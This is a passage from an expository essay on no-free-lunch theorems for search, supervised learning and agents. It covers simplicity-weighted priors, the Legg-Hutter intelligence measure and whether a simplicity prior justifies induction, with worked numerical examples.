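A searcher rarely cares about all possible functions, but algorithms can also tie on smaller sets. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that, when functions are weighted equally, all algorithms tie on a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation (restated in Whitley, 2004, *New Insights about No Free Lunch*). This means that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the inputs.

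The set 100, 010, 001 is closed, because moving the 1 to any of the three places gives a function in the set. Whatever order an algorithm uses, it finds the 1 on its first query for one function, on its second for another and on its third for the last, so the average is two queries. The set 100, 110 is not closed. Both functions have a 1 at A and a 0 at C, so starting at A helps. Closing the set requires four more functions, and the table shows the effect of adding them.

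| Function | Queries to find a 1 in the order A, B, C | Queries to find a 1 in the order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Starting at A saves three queries on the original pair but takes three extra on the added functions. Whitley concludes that, in general, if one algorithm does better than another on a benchmark, it must do worse on the functions that would have to be added to close the set.

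We can see why all algorithms tie on a closed set by grouping its functions by how many times each value occurs. For three inputs and two values there are four possible groups: 000 alone, the three functions with a single 1, the three with two 1s, and 111 alone. A closed set contains either all of a group or none of it. If an algorithm is told which group the function belongs to, it can work out which values are still to come. But, as *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains, every arrangement of those values over the remaining inputs is equally likely, so it makes no difference which input the algorithm tries next. An algorithm that isn't told the group has less information, so it can't do better either.

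In the other direction, suppose a set contains 100 but not 010. One algorithm queries A, B, C and another queries B, A, C. An algorithm scores one point if it sees the values 1, 0, 0 in that order, and zero otherwise. The algorithm that starts at A scores a point on the function 100. The one that starts at B could score only on 010, which isn't in the set, so their average scores differ. The same construction works for any set with a missing shuffle. It proves only that some pair of algorithms differs under some score, and that difference may be far from a useful advantage.

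Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to unequal weights. All algorithms tie if and only if functions in the same group, meaning functions that are shuffles of one another, have the same weight. Weights can differ between groups. For example, give 000 a weight of 0.4, each function with a single 1 a weight of 0.1, each function with two 1s a weight of 0.05, and 111 a weight of 0.15. Every algorithm still finds a 1 within two queries with probability 0.5. To escape the theorem, an argument must therefore show that weights differ within a group, not just that some problems are more common than others.

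### How rare the condition is

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. With three inputs and two values, the eight functions form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets. A closed set is a union of whole groups, and the four groups have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty unions, so about 6% of the sets are closed. Their formula gives 31 closed sets out of 65,535 with four inputs, and 511 out of about 10⁷⁷ with eight.

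This is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one chooses a class of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint recognise this and argue that the rare closed sets aren't the ones that matter in practice. In most real problems some inputs are neighbours, and the function can't change arbitrarily fast between them. Suppose a town's temperature varies by 20 degrees over a day but never by more than 5 degrees from one hour to the next. Shuffling the hourly readings can put the warmest hour next to the coldest, which breaks the limit, so the set of possible temperature records isn't closed. A similar argument applies if the functions have fewer local minima than their values would allow. *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (Streeter, 2003) shows that the no-free-lunch result also fails for functions with sufficiently short descriptions.

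Even so, algorithms can have almost equal averages over a set that is nearly closed. If we remove one function from the 2²⁵⁶ functions with eight binary features and a yes-or-no value, the theorem no longer applies, but the averages barely change. How much a good algorithm can gain depends on how far the weights are from the symmetric case, and Igel and Toussaint's count doesn't measure that distance.

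### Matching the algorithm to the weights

Wolpert and Macready describe an algorithm's expected score as the inner product of two lists, one with its score on each function and the other with each function's weight. This means multiplying each score by the matching weight and adding the results. The weighted intelligence measures that Alexander and colleagues study have the same form.

In the example with three inputs, suppose an algorithm scores 1 on a function if it finds a 1 within two queries, and 0 if it doesn't. The fixed algorithm fails on 000 and 001, and the adaptive one fails on 000 and 100. Every algorithm's list of scores has six 1s and two 0s. A better design can't change these numbers, but it can move the failures to functions with little weight. If 001 has more weight than 100, the adaptive algorithm has the higher expected score. Wolpert and Macready say that an algorithm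 is aligned with the weights when its list of scores matches the list of weights well. In their view, years of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, have produced algorithms aligned with the instances that interest researchers, even though no one has written down the weights of those instances.

### The average version for supervised learning

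Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain Wolpert's results for learning with the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possibilities for those two. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both in one case, right about one in two cases and wrong about both in one case, so its average error over the four is 1/2. This holds whatever the first six bowls tasted like, so the average error is also 1/2 over all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds.

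Predicting a sequence gives a similar tie. Suppose the learner guesses each morning whether that day's bowl will be tasty, for three days, using only the results of earlier days. There are 128 possible rules for doing this and eight possible histories. For any rule, each pattern of right and wrong guesses, such as right, wrong, right, comes from exactly one history, because each day's guess and whether it was right determine what happened that day. Every rule therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. A rule that predicts the past will continue has the same record across the eight histories as one that always predicts a change.

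Wolpert's theorem also covers labels that are partly random. Every learner has the same expected error on inputs it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible relationships between inputs and labels. The theorem requires two conditions that are easy to overlook.

The theorem holds only when error is measured on unseen inputs. If seen inputs also counted, a learner that remembers the six bowls it has tasted and guesses the other two would have an average error of 1/8 over all eight kinds, while one that ignores its data would have an average error of 1/2. Wolpert leaves out the seen inputs because he wants to measure generalisation rather than memory. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most of learning theory includes them.

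The theorem also depends on how mistakes are scored. It holds when the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but not for every other scoring rule. Suppose a learner may answer with any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the square of its error. If the true labels are equally likely to be 0 and 1, a learner that always answers 1/2 has a loss of 1/4, even if it has learned nothing about the labels, while one that answers only 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2.

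Giving every labelling equal weight is the same as deciding the label of each kind of bowl by a fair coin toss. The six bowls already tasted then give no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the uniform weights as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. On that reading, the tie between all learners is unsurprising, and anyone who believes learning is possible already has a reason to reject the weights.

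### Choosing the worst method on purpose

Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing between learning methods. It holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest and selects the one that best predicts the part held back. Anti-cross-validation selects the one that predicts it worst. Once the list of candidate methods is fixed, each procedure is itself a rule that turns data into predictions, so the theorem covers both. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes that neither has an advantage unless we assume something about how the candidate methods relate to the problems. He adds that no one has stated this assumption formally, although scientists rely on it whenever they test a theory on new data.

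Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree with the further conclusion that cross-validation has no justification. They argue that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as taking only data, whereas many standard methods also take a model, a set of hypotheses that the user supplies to express assumptions about the world. We can then ask whether a method does as well as possible with whatever model it gets, and learning theory can show that cross-validation is better than its opposite in this sense.

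Wolpert objects that many of these guarantees count error on inputs already seen, and that they hold the unknown truth fixed while averaging over data sets, although in practice we know the data and not the truth. He does mention a possible defence of cross-validation, which is that it may sometimes beat anti-cross-validation by a wide margin but never lose by a wide margin, as in the example with 27 functions. No one has shown this, but it would explain why it is so hard to construct problems on which anti-cross-validation clearly wins.

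### The worst-case version

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* contains a different theorem with the same name. It applies to any learner that sorts inputs into two classes and sees fewer training examples than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a distribution of cases on which some function makes no mistakes, but the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. No learner is universal, because each fails on some distribution where another would succeed. Hirata (2025) published a computer-checked proof of the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

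The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs and, like the average version, gives equal weight to every way of labelling them. The learner sees at most m of the inputs, so at least half are new to it. Averaged over the labellings, it is wrong half the time on the new inputs, so its average error is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average, so the learner's expected error on that labelling is at least 1/4.

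The last step is to turn an average into a probability. Let q be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in that case and below 1/8 otherwise, so the expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8. This bound is at least 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7.

In the average version, all learners have the same average error, but only with suitable weights over problems and only on unseen inputs. The worst-case version has no weights over problems, counts both seen and unseen inputs, and does not compare learners. Suppose that in nearly all the problems we face, similar bowls taste similar. A learner that relies on this could have a far lower average error than one that guesses at random, and the worst-case theorem would still be true of both. Anyone who uses the worst-case theorem to argue that all learners are equally good has confused it with Wolpert's average version.

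The bad distribution also depends on the learner and on m. With 100 training examples, the proof uses a problem with 200 equally likely inputs. If the learner gets 2,000 examples of that problem, it has about a 99% chance of seeing every input, and then it only needs to remember the labels. There is still some problem the learner will do badly on with 2,000 examples, but that problem has to have more inputs.

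### Conservation of bias

Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, express the trade-off without requiring the set of problems to be closed. They consider an algorithm that searches for any member of a target set, and they measure the average chance that a query finds one. The algorithm may use an information resource, which is anything that guides the search, such as training data. The algorithm's bias towards a target set is its chance of success minus that of a uniformly random guess.

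By the conservation theorem, an algorithm's biases towards all targets of the same size add up to zero. Suppose a prize is in one of three places, and an algorithm looks in them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A random guess succeeds one time in three, so the biases are about +0.37, −0.13 and −0.23. They cancel because the algorithm's probabilities always add up to 1, so a higher chance in one place means a lower chance elsewhere.

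They also prove that an algorithm with no bias towards its target does no better than random guessing, which follows from defining bias as the amount by which the algorithm beats random guessing. Another theorem implies that if a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the target and the algorithm has no bias, at most 1% of information resources, weighted by how likely they are, can give the algorithm a 10% chance per query.

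The conservation theorem assumes that the distribution of information resources stays the same when the target changes. In practice, the information usually depends on the target. For example, if a note always gives the location of a prize, an algorithm that reads the note finds the prize wherever it is. This is consistent with the theorem because moving the prize also changes the note. Montañez and colleagues say that such dependence is the basis of all successful machine learning. Their theorem limits what an algorithm can do through its own preferences, but it doesn't determine how much the algorithm can learn from informative data.

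### What the theorems leave out

None of these results takes computing time into account. Wolpert and Macready count queries and say that measures such as clock time are outside their scope. Two algorithms can tie under the theorem even if one takes a second to choose its next input and the other takes a year to choose the same one. The search theorem also applies only to algorithms that treat the function as a black box. It doesn't cover branch and bound, a method that rules out whole groups of solutions by examining partial ones.

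The ban on repeated queries excludes many algorithms as people run them. In the example with three inputs, an algorithm that queries A twice finds a 1 for half of the functions instead of three-quarters. Whitley notes that methods which focus on promising areas are especially likely to repeat queries. If repeats count, these methods do worse on average than going through the inputs in order. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) adds that algorithms which revisit inputs break the symmetry that the theorem needs. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct queries because repeats distort comparisons between algorithms. The number of repeats depends on the problem as well as the algorithm, so they could not simply filter the effect out of the mathematics.

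The theorems also don't establish how often each problem occurs. Wolpert writes that "in no sense should they be interpreted as advocating" a uniform distribution. He uses equal weights as a tool for comparing algorithms before anyone has specified which problems matter. He takes the main lesson to be that an algorithm that beats random search on some functions loses to it by the same total amount on the rest, so anyone who prefers that algorithm has to argue for weights that favour the functions on which it wins.

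Wolpert also warns that it isn't enough to say that the real world has structure. If we average over every way of distributing the weights, all algorithms tie again, because each function has the same average weight by symmetry. Someone who sees no reason to weight all functions equally may see no reason to weight all distributions equally either. But the practical advice that Wolpert and Macready draw from this result doesn't depend on the average. Structure justifies the choice of an algorithm only if we know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that uses it. Hill climbing is a sensible choice for a problem where nearby inputs have similar values, but knowing only that a problem has some pattern gives us no reason to prefer hill climbing to hill descending.

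## Whether the theorems apply to agents, and what simplicity weighting changes

An agent in one of Legg and Hutter's environments has a more complicated problem than the searchers and learners in the no-free-lunch theorems, because each reward can depend on everything it has done so far. Even so, the theorems were soon used to argue against universal intelligence. Edmonds (2008), in *The social embedding of intelligence*, holds that tests of social interaction characterise intelligence better. According to Legg and Hutter, who answered the chapter before its publication, Edmonds also argued that Wolpert and Macready's theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. If the theorem applied to agents, they would all have the same average success, and the measure couldn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and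 the Turing Test*, still write of "any putative general intelligence", contrasting it with the human kind that the Turing test checks for.

Legg and Hutter replied that their weights aren't uniform. They also allowed that a more general theorem might limit how high a computable agent can score, though they knew of none. The limit wouldn't apply to AIXI, which is uncomputable. They thought such a theorem would suggest that their definition was too broad. If people scored above the limit, something in human thinking would have to be uncomputable.

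The reply is right about the original theorem, but Igel and Toussaint's result shows that unequal weights alone aren't enough to avoid a no-free-lunch result. The reply also doesn't settle whether any no-free-lunch theorem holds for agents.

### Hibbard's finite-state theorem

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proved a no-free-lunch theorem for agents in environments that are finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the agent's action together determine its next state, the observation and the reward. For example, a turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again.

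Hibbard gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, but machines of different sizes can have different weights. For each size, the test lasts a fixed number of turns, and an agent's value is a weighted average of its rewards in those turns. He also requires that a machine never revisit a state, which serves the same purpose as the ban on repeated queries in the search theorem. Under these assumptions, every agent has the same score, the unweighted average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 1/2.

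A case with two turns shows why. In each turn the agent chooses A or B and gets a reward of 0 or 1. An environment's reward table has two entries for the first turn, one for each action, and four for the second, because the second reward can depend on the actions in both turns. Each of the six entries can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tables. Every table meets Hibbard's condition, because the machine that implements it starts in one state, moves to one of two others depending on the first action, and stops after the second turn.

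The agent's first action picks out one entry, which is 1 in half of the tables. Its second action picks out a different entry, which is 1 in half of the tables that fit what the agent has seen. Every policy therefore collects 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 on average, whether it learns from the first reward, ignores it or draws the wrong conclusion from it.

For any state and action, Hibbard's general proof groups together the machines that are identical except for the reward they give when the agent takes that action in that state. The machine can't have been in that state before, so nothing the agent has seen depends on this reward. The agent is therefore equally likely to reach that state and take that action, on any given turn, in every machine of the group. Adding over all states and actions, each possible reward turns up equally often on each turn. The average reward on every turn is therefore the plain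 average of the possible rewards, so the overall average is the same however we weight the turns.

The condition on repeated states is essential. A machine with a single state returns to it after every turn, so each action always gives the same reward. With two actions, A and B, and rewards of 0 or 1, there are only four such machines. One policy starts with A, repeats its action after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0. The opposite policy also starts with A, but switches after a reward of 1 and repeats after a reward of 0.

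| Reward for A | Reward for B | Repeat after reward, otherwise switch | Switch after reward, otherwise repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The policies don't tie even though these four machines have equal weights, so whether agents tie also depends on what we weight equally.

Hibbard defends the condition on physical grounds. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information, which would make it a finite-state machine, and argues that the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from ever repeating a state. This supports the condition but not the equal weights. A machine that always rewards A and counts the turns also never repeats a state, so a universe without repetition can be easy to learn about. But when every table has equal weight, such machines are a small minority,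 making up 4 of the 64 in the two-turn case.

Hibbard doesn't recommend the equal weights either. He concludes that they make past behaviour useless as evidence about future behaviour, and that a useful measure needs weights under which agents can predict the future from the past. In a shorter 2009 version of the paper, he identifies this as the idea behind weights based on Kolmogorov complexity. He prefers to use programs in an ordinary programming language, with minimum and maximum lengths and with numbers for actions and observations. Short programs that mix arithmetic with conditions tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, so an agent can learn from similar situations, as people do in a world where nothing repeats exactly.

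### What simplicity weights do to the example

We can now add simplicity weights to the two-turn game. Suppose a program that starts with 1 has two more bits, which give the constant rewards for A and B. A program that starts with 0 has six more bits, which fill in the whole table. The four constant tables then have 3-bit programs, and all 64 tables have 7-bit programs. No program is the beginning of another. The short programs have a total weight of 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, and so do the long ones, at 64 × 1/128 = 1/2.

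If we add up the weights of all the programs, the policy that repeats after a reward scores

½ × 1.25 + ½ × 1 = 1.125

and its opposite scores ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 1 = 0.875. No policy can beat 1.125 with these weights. (The Legg-Hutter measure caps total reward at 1, which we could respect by halving every reward and hence every score.)

Each constant table has two programs here, one short and one long. Legg and Hutter count only the shortest program for each environment, which changes the scores to about 1.09 and 0.85 but leaves their order the same. The policy that repeats after a reward still does better than its opposite on some tables and worse on the other 60, where it averages 0.98 and its opposite averages 1.02. Simplicity weights don't remove this trade-off, but they make the losses count for less.

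Some other unequal weights would leave all policies tied. Suppose each of the six entries is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The table with six 1s then has a weight of about 0.53, and the table with six 0s has a weight of one in a million. But the first reward gives no information about any other entry, and every policy has an expected total reward of 1.8. To complete Legg and Hutter's reply, one has to show that their weights make the past informative about the future.

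The effect of simplicity weighting depends on the reference machine. Hibbard looked for a reference machine that would make all agents score almost the same on the Legg-Hutter measure. He could give equal weight to programs for all the non-repeating machines of one size, but many of those machines behave identically. The measure counts each behaviour only once, so his proof failed, though he noted that it would work for a measure that summed over programs.

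The 64 tables avoid this difficulty because no two of them behave alike. We can choose a universal machine that has a seven-bit program for each table and on which every other program starts with a very long string of zeros. If the rewards are halved and there are none after the second turn, the tables add 64 × 1/128 × 1/2 = 1/4 to every agent's score. By lengthening the string of zeros, we can make the total from all other environments as small as we like. This machine is contrived but still universal, so weighting by program length alone does not guarantee a noticeable difference between agents' scores.

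### How much a learner gains

With a less contrived machine, the size of the gain from simplicity weighting depends on the kind of problem. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied learners that see the correct labels, 0 or 1, for some of a finite set of inputs and must label the rest. Lattimore and Hutter weighted each labelling by a universal prior, which is roughly the chance that a universal machine prints that labelling when each bit of its program is set by a coin flip.

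Lattimore and Hutter first prove that some learner has an average error below 1/2. Suppose the labels of all but two inputs are known, and all of those labels are 1. A very short program labels every input 1, however many inputs there are. If one or both of the last two labels are 0, the program must also locate the exception, and the weights of these alternatives shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Guessing 1 is therefore better than chance. For all other training data, either "always 0" or "always 1" does no worse than chance on the weighted average, so the learner can use that and keep its gain from the all-1s case. They call this result "extremely weak". It doesn't establish how far below 1/2 the error is, and the proof uses only one very simple pattern.

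Their second result is stronger. It concerns a learner that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with the training data. Let n be the number of inputs, θ the share with known labels, and K the complexity of the true labelling when the inputs are given. If n is large, θ is small and the inputs are themselves easy to describe, the learner's error rate on the remaining inputs is at most about

2K / (θn)

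For example, if there are a million inputs, the learner knows the labels of 10% of them, and a 1,000-bit program gives the true labels, then the bound is about 2%. The full formula contains constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 bits each, which could add about one percentage point to the bound.

The proof relies on the training inputs being chosen at random. Suppose the learner's labelling agreed with the truth on all the training inputs but disagreed on many others. Both labellings have short descriptions, so together they would give a short description of many inputs that aren't in the training set. That description could be used to compress the list of training inputs. But a randomly chosen list can't be compressed much, so the two labellings can't disagree on many inputs.

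A learner can fail completely on a simple problem if its training data are not well selected. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the sixteen four-bit strings, each labelled with its first bit. If the training data are the eight strings from 0000 to 0111, every training label is 0. The simplest consistent rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong about the other eight strings. Lattimore and Hutter believe that without good training data even the best algorithm is unlikely to do well under a universal prior.

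This second result applies to each labelling separately, not to an average over problems, and guarantees a low error only if the labelling is simple. Once K exceeds half the number of training labels, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. The algorithm is uncomputable, although Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression programs could approximate it. They describe its bias as universal because it doesn't favour one style of structured problem over another.

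### How little a searcher gains

The results for search are less favourable. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) weights each function by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity given the lists of possible inputs and values, and then scales the weights to add up to 1. It measures a search algorithm by the number of queries needed to find the function's maximum.

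Everitt and colleagues prove that algorithms don't all perform equally well by comparing functions that are 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first input, a program of fixed length describes the function, however many inputs there are. But there is one such function for each input, and there aren't enough short programs to describe them all. With a million inputs, at least one of the functions needs a program of about 19 bits or more. Once there are enough inputs, two of these functions must therefore have different weights, even though they are shuffles of each other. By Igel and Toussaint's condition, the algorithms then can't all perform equally well. Everitt and colleagues prove separately that the number of queries needed to find the maximum also differs between algorithms.

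The same functions also limit the gain. Everitt and colleagues call them needle-in-a-haystack functions, because a searcher that finds a 0 learns only that the needle is somewhere else. All of them are fairly simple, since a program only has to contain the position of the needle, which takes about 20 bits for a million inputs. Doubling the number of inputs adds one bit to a typical program and halves its weight, but it also doubles the number of needle functions, so their total weight doesn't shrink toward zero.

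If the needle is equally likely to be in any position, every algorithm needs on average about half as many queries as there are inputs. Suppose an even spread over needle functions makes up 1% of the total weight. These functions then add about 5,000 queries to any algorithm's average with a million inputs, and about 5 million with a billion. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove that the expected number of queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even for an algorithm that no computer could run. A good algorithm can therefore beat random search by at most a constant factor.

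Everitt and colleagues give another argument for computable algorithms, which also covers many other ways of scoring a search. A short program can simulate any given algorithm on every function and print the one on which it does worst. That function is therefore not much more complex than the algorithm, so a simplicity weighting always gives it some weight. The resulting bound can be extremely weak. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, they put the constant in the bound at around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound only rises above one query when there are more than about 10³⁰ inputs. They caution against being too pessimistic about these limits, because the constants are likely to be very small in practice.

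Search differs from supervised learning here because a function can be simple to describe while its maximum is hard to find. Everitt and colleagues connect this with the choice between exploring and exploiting. A searcher must choose between queries that might be informative and those that might find the maximum, whereas Lattimore and Hutter's learner does not choose its data.

Agents can face the same difficulty. Suppose an environment is a lock with a 20-bit code that gives the full reward when it opens. There are about a million of these locks, and nearly all have programs of about the same length, so their weights are nearly equal. The Legg-Hutter measure doesn't penalize delay, so an agent that tries every code gets the full reward from all of them. But if the locks jam after the first wrong code, any fixed guess opens only one of them. Simplicity weights can separate good agents from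 bad ones in other environments, but they don't help any agent with these locks.

### Neural networks and universal induction

The search and classification results concern ideal procedures, but there is some evidence that working systems have a similar bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compares neural networks with a simple learner that considers only hypotheses below a complexity limit. The target functions give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 combinations of seven binary features. Both kinds of learner do better than chance when the target function is simple, though the no-free-lunch theorem rules out any such advantage on average over all functions.

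In September 2026, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland made a broader case in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They point out that neural networks' ability to approximate any function can't explain why they generalise, because histograms have the same ability. A better explanation needs some preference among the functions that fit the data. They cite a proof that in wide networks, unusually large regions of the possible settings produce functions that much narrower networks could also compute, so a random search for settings that fit the data is more likely to find one of these functions. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to approximate universal prediction using only the output of random programs. These results are suggestive, but a narrow network isn't the same as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that no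 one yet knows whether the bias extends to short programs in general, or what it means for practical training methods.

Their main argument is that experience cannot supply a bias if every possible series of problems counts the same. The no-free-lunch argument then applies to series of problems as well as to single problems, so the problems already solved give no information about the next one.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Each creature in a large population computes a function that takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It survives a day only if it returns the number it is given. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so the survivors all return those three correctly. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 returns a new number correctly on the fourth day, which is no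 better than chance. Selection can only produce creatures that generalise if the original population contained more of some functions than others. They argue that it would have, because simple arrangements of molecules occur more often than complicated ones.

For prediction, they recommend a version of Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. They score predictors by log loss, which is 1 bit if the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. If a program has weight w, the combined predictor gives the data at least w times the probability that the program gives them, so the combined predictor's total loss exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, even after a million predictions.

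This guarantee holds for every possible sequence without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorems, because it only compares the combined predictor with its members. On a series of coin tosses, ordinary predictors all lose about one bit per toss or more, and so does the combination.

The guarantee is of little use if the best predictor needs a very long program. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the reference machine access to all the information that the person or system making the prediction already has. A program then needs only a pointer to that information. For someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify the whole text. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the reference machine could not access.

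This is a strong argument for the combined predictor, at least if computing time doesn't matter. The title's claim that explaining generalisation *requires* universal induction goes further than the theorem, which shows that one particular mixture does nearly as well as any method available to us. Ebtekar and colleagues mention that several other constructions seem to have similar properties, and in the paper they make the more modest claim that theirs is the only known answer.

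### Does a simplicity prior justify induction or assume it?

An obvious objection to all these results is that they are circular. Under a simplicity prior, simple patterns usually continue only because the prior gives more weight to the cases in which they do.

Everitt and colleagues try to derive the prior from a weaker assumption, that some unknown computer program generated the function we face. If we treat programs alike, by letting a coin decide each bit, simple functions get more weight. But the assumption excludes no function with finitely many inputs, because a program can always generate such a function by listing its values. All the bias comes from treating programs alike instead of functions. If we treat functions alike, the no-free-lunch theorem applies again. Everitt and colleagues prefer to treat programs alike partly because the results agree with Occam's razor. That is reasonable,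 but it means the derivation can't count as independent support for the razor.

Wolpert answers that a preference for simplicity needs the same defence as any other. In a 1996 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, he wrote that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm". That user must show that the true weights over problems favour the algorithm. Wolpert applies the same reasoning to scientists, and finds no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to that of a rival who chooses between theories by a different rule.

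Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify his weights too, because his claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on uniform ones, and that he hasn't done so. He argues that uniform weights are the average over all possible weightings, but that average then needs its own justification. They also ask what weights over problems are supposed to mean. If the weights are degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that uniform ones are objectively correct. If they are physical chances, as Wolpert seems to intend, it isn't clear why we should think learning problems come from a distribution at all.

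Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the dispute to David Hume's argument about induction. Hume held that logic can't prove that induction will work, because its failure involves no contradiction. Past success can't prove it either, because that argument would itself rely on induction. The no-free-lunch theorems resemble the first half of Hume's argument. The sceptical conclusion also needs the idea that all induction depends on one general assumption, such as that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who reject this idea. Every inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can rely on different assumptions. A doctor who tests a drug assumes that future patients will resemble the ones in the trial in certain ways, and can give evidence for this without any view on whether the universe is simple. That evidence depends on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg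 and Grünwald admit that each assumption may need justifying in turn, without end.

This answer supports a simplicity prior in some uses more than others. If someone has a reason to expect short descriptions in a particular problem, the prior encodes that reason, and a method that uses the prior well is justified relative to it. Using the prior as a default for every problem is closer to making the grand assumption that Sterkenburg and Grünwald want to avoid, and it is also subject to worst-case no-free-lunch results. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved one such result for prediction in 1963. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which every term is the opposite of the one the predictor considers more likely. That sequence is also computable, so another program predicts it perfectly. Putnam's argument doesn't cover Solomonoff induction, but only because Solomonoff induction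 is uncomputable.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer the charge of circularity better than Everitt and colleagues do, because their guarantee doesn't depend on the world being simple. They favour short programs because those are the methods we could find and use. If the combined predictor does badly, every method available to us does about as badly or worse. This is a good reason to use the predictor but not to expect it to succeed, since all the accessible methods could be wrong together, for example if the Sun fails to rise tomorrow.

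The charge matters less for the Legg-Hutter measure than for a theory of prediction. The scores of 1.125 and 0.875 in the two-turn game follow from the chosen weights by arithmetic and would be the same in a world where simple patterns never lasted. Legg and Hutter need a further argument only if they want a high score to predict success at the tasks an agent will actually meet.

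## Concentrating weight on few tasks or spreading it over many

Simplicity weighting is one way of making some tasks count for more than others. If a single task has all the weight, the best agent is whichever does best at that task, however badly it does at others. If every possible task of some kind has equal weight, all agents tie, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. A useful measure of generality needs a weighting between these extremes.

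### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are eight tasks, each with a score from 0 to 1. A specialist scores 1.0 on its favoured task and 0.1 on each of the other seven. A generalist scores 0.6 on all eight. If the favoured task has weight w, the specialist's average is

w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9w

The generalist averages 0.6 whatever the weights. With equal weights, w is 1/8 and the specialist averages 0.21. The two agents tie when w is 5/9, or about 0.56, and the specialist scores higher at any larger w.

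Spreading the weight helps the generalist here, but adding more tasks can eliminate its lead. Suppose each task has a twin that looks the same until the end, then awards 1 minus the score the original would have given. An agent can't tell which version it is in, so it behaves the same in both, and its two scores add to 1. The specialist scores 0 on the twin of its favoured task and 0.9 on the other twins, while the generalist scores 0.4 on every twin. With equal weights on all sixteen tasks, every agent averages 0.5, including these two.

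Even one task and its twin produce this tie if they have equal weight. If the twins have a smaller share of the weight, t, the gap between any two agents is multiplied by 1 − 2t. For example, if reversing the score adds one bit to each task's shortest program, simplicity weighting gives each twin half the weight of its original. Then t is 1/3, and the generalist's lead at otherwise equal weights falls from 0.39 to 0.13.

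### The effective number of tasks

To say how spread out a set of weights is, we can ask how many equally weighted tasks would be as spread out. One answer uses entropy, which is the weighted average of log₂(1/w) over all tasks. If the entropy is H bits, the effective number of tasks is 2ᴴ. Eight equal weights have an entropy of 3 bits, so the effective number is 8, as it should be. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on cover infinitely many tasks, but their entropy is

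1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2 bits

so they are only as spread out as 4 equal tasks.

The effective number of tasks can also be defined as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. That sum is the chance that two tasks drawn at random according to the weights are the same. With n equally weighted tasks, the sum is 1/n, so the effective number is n. For the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is 1/3 and the effective number is 3.

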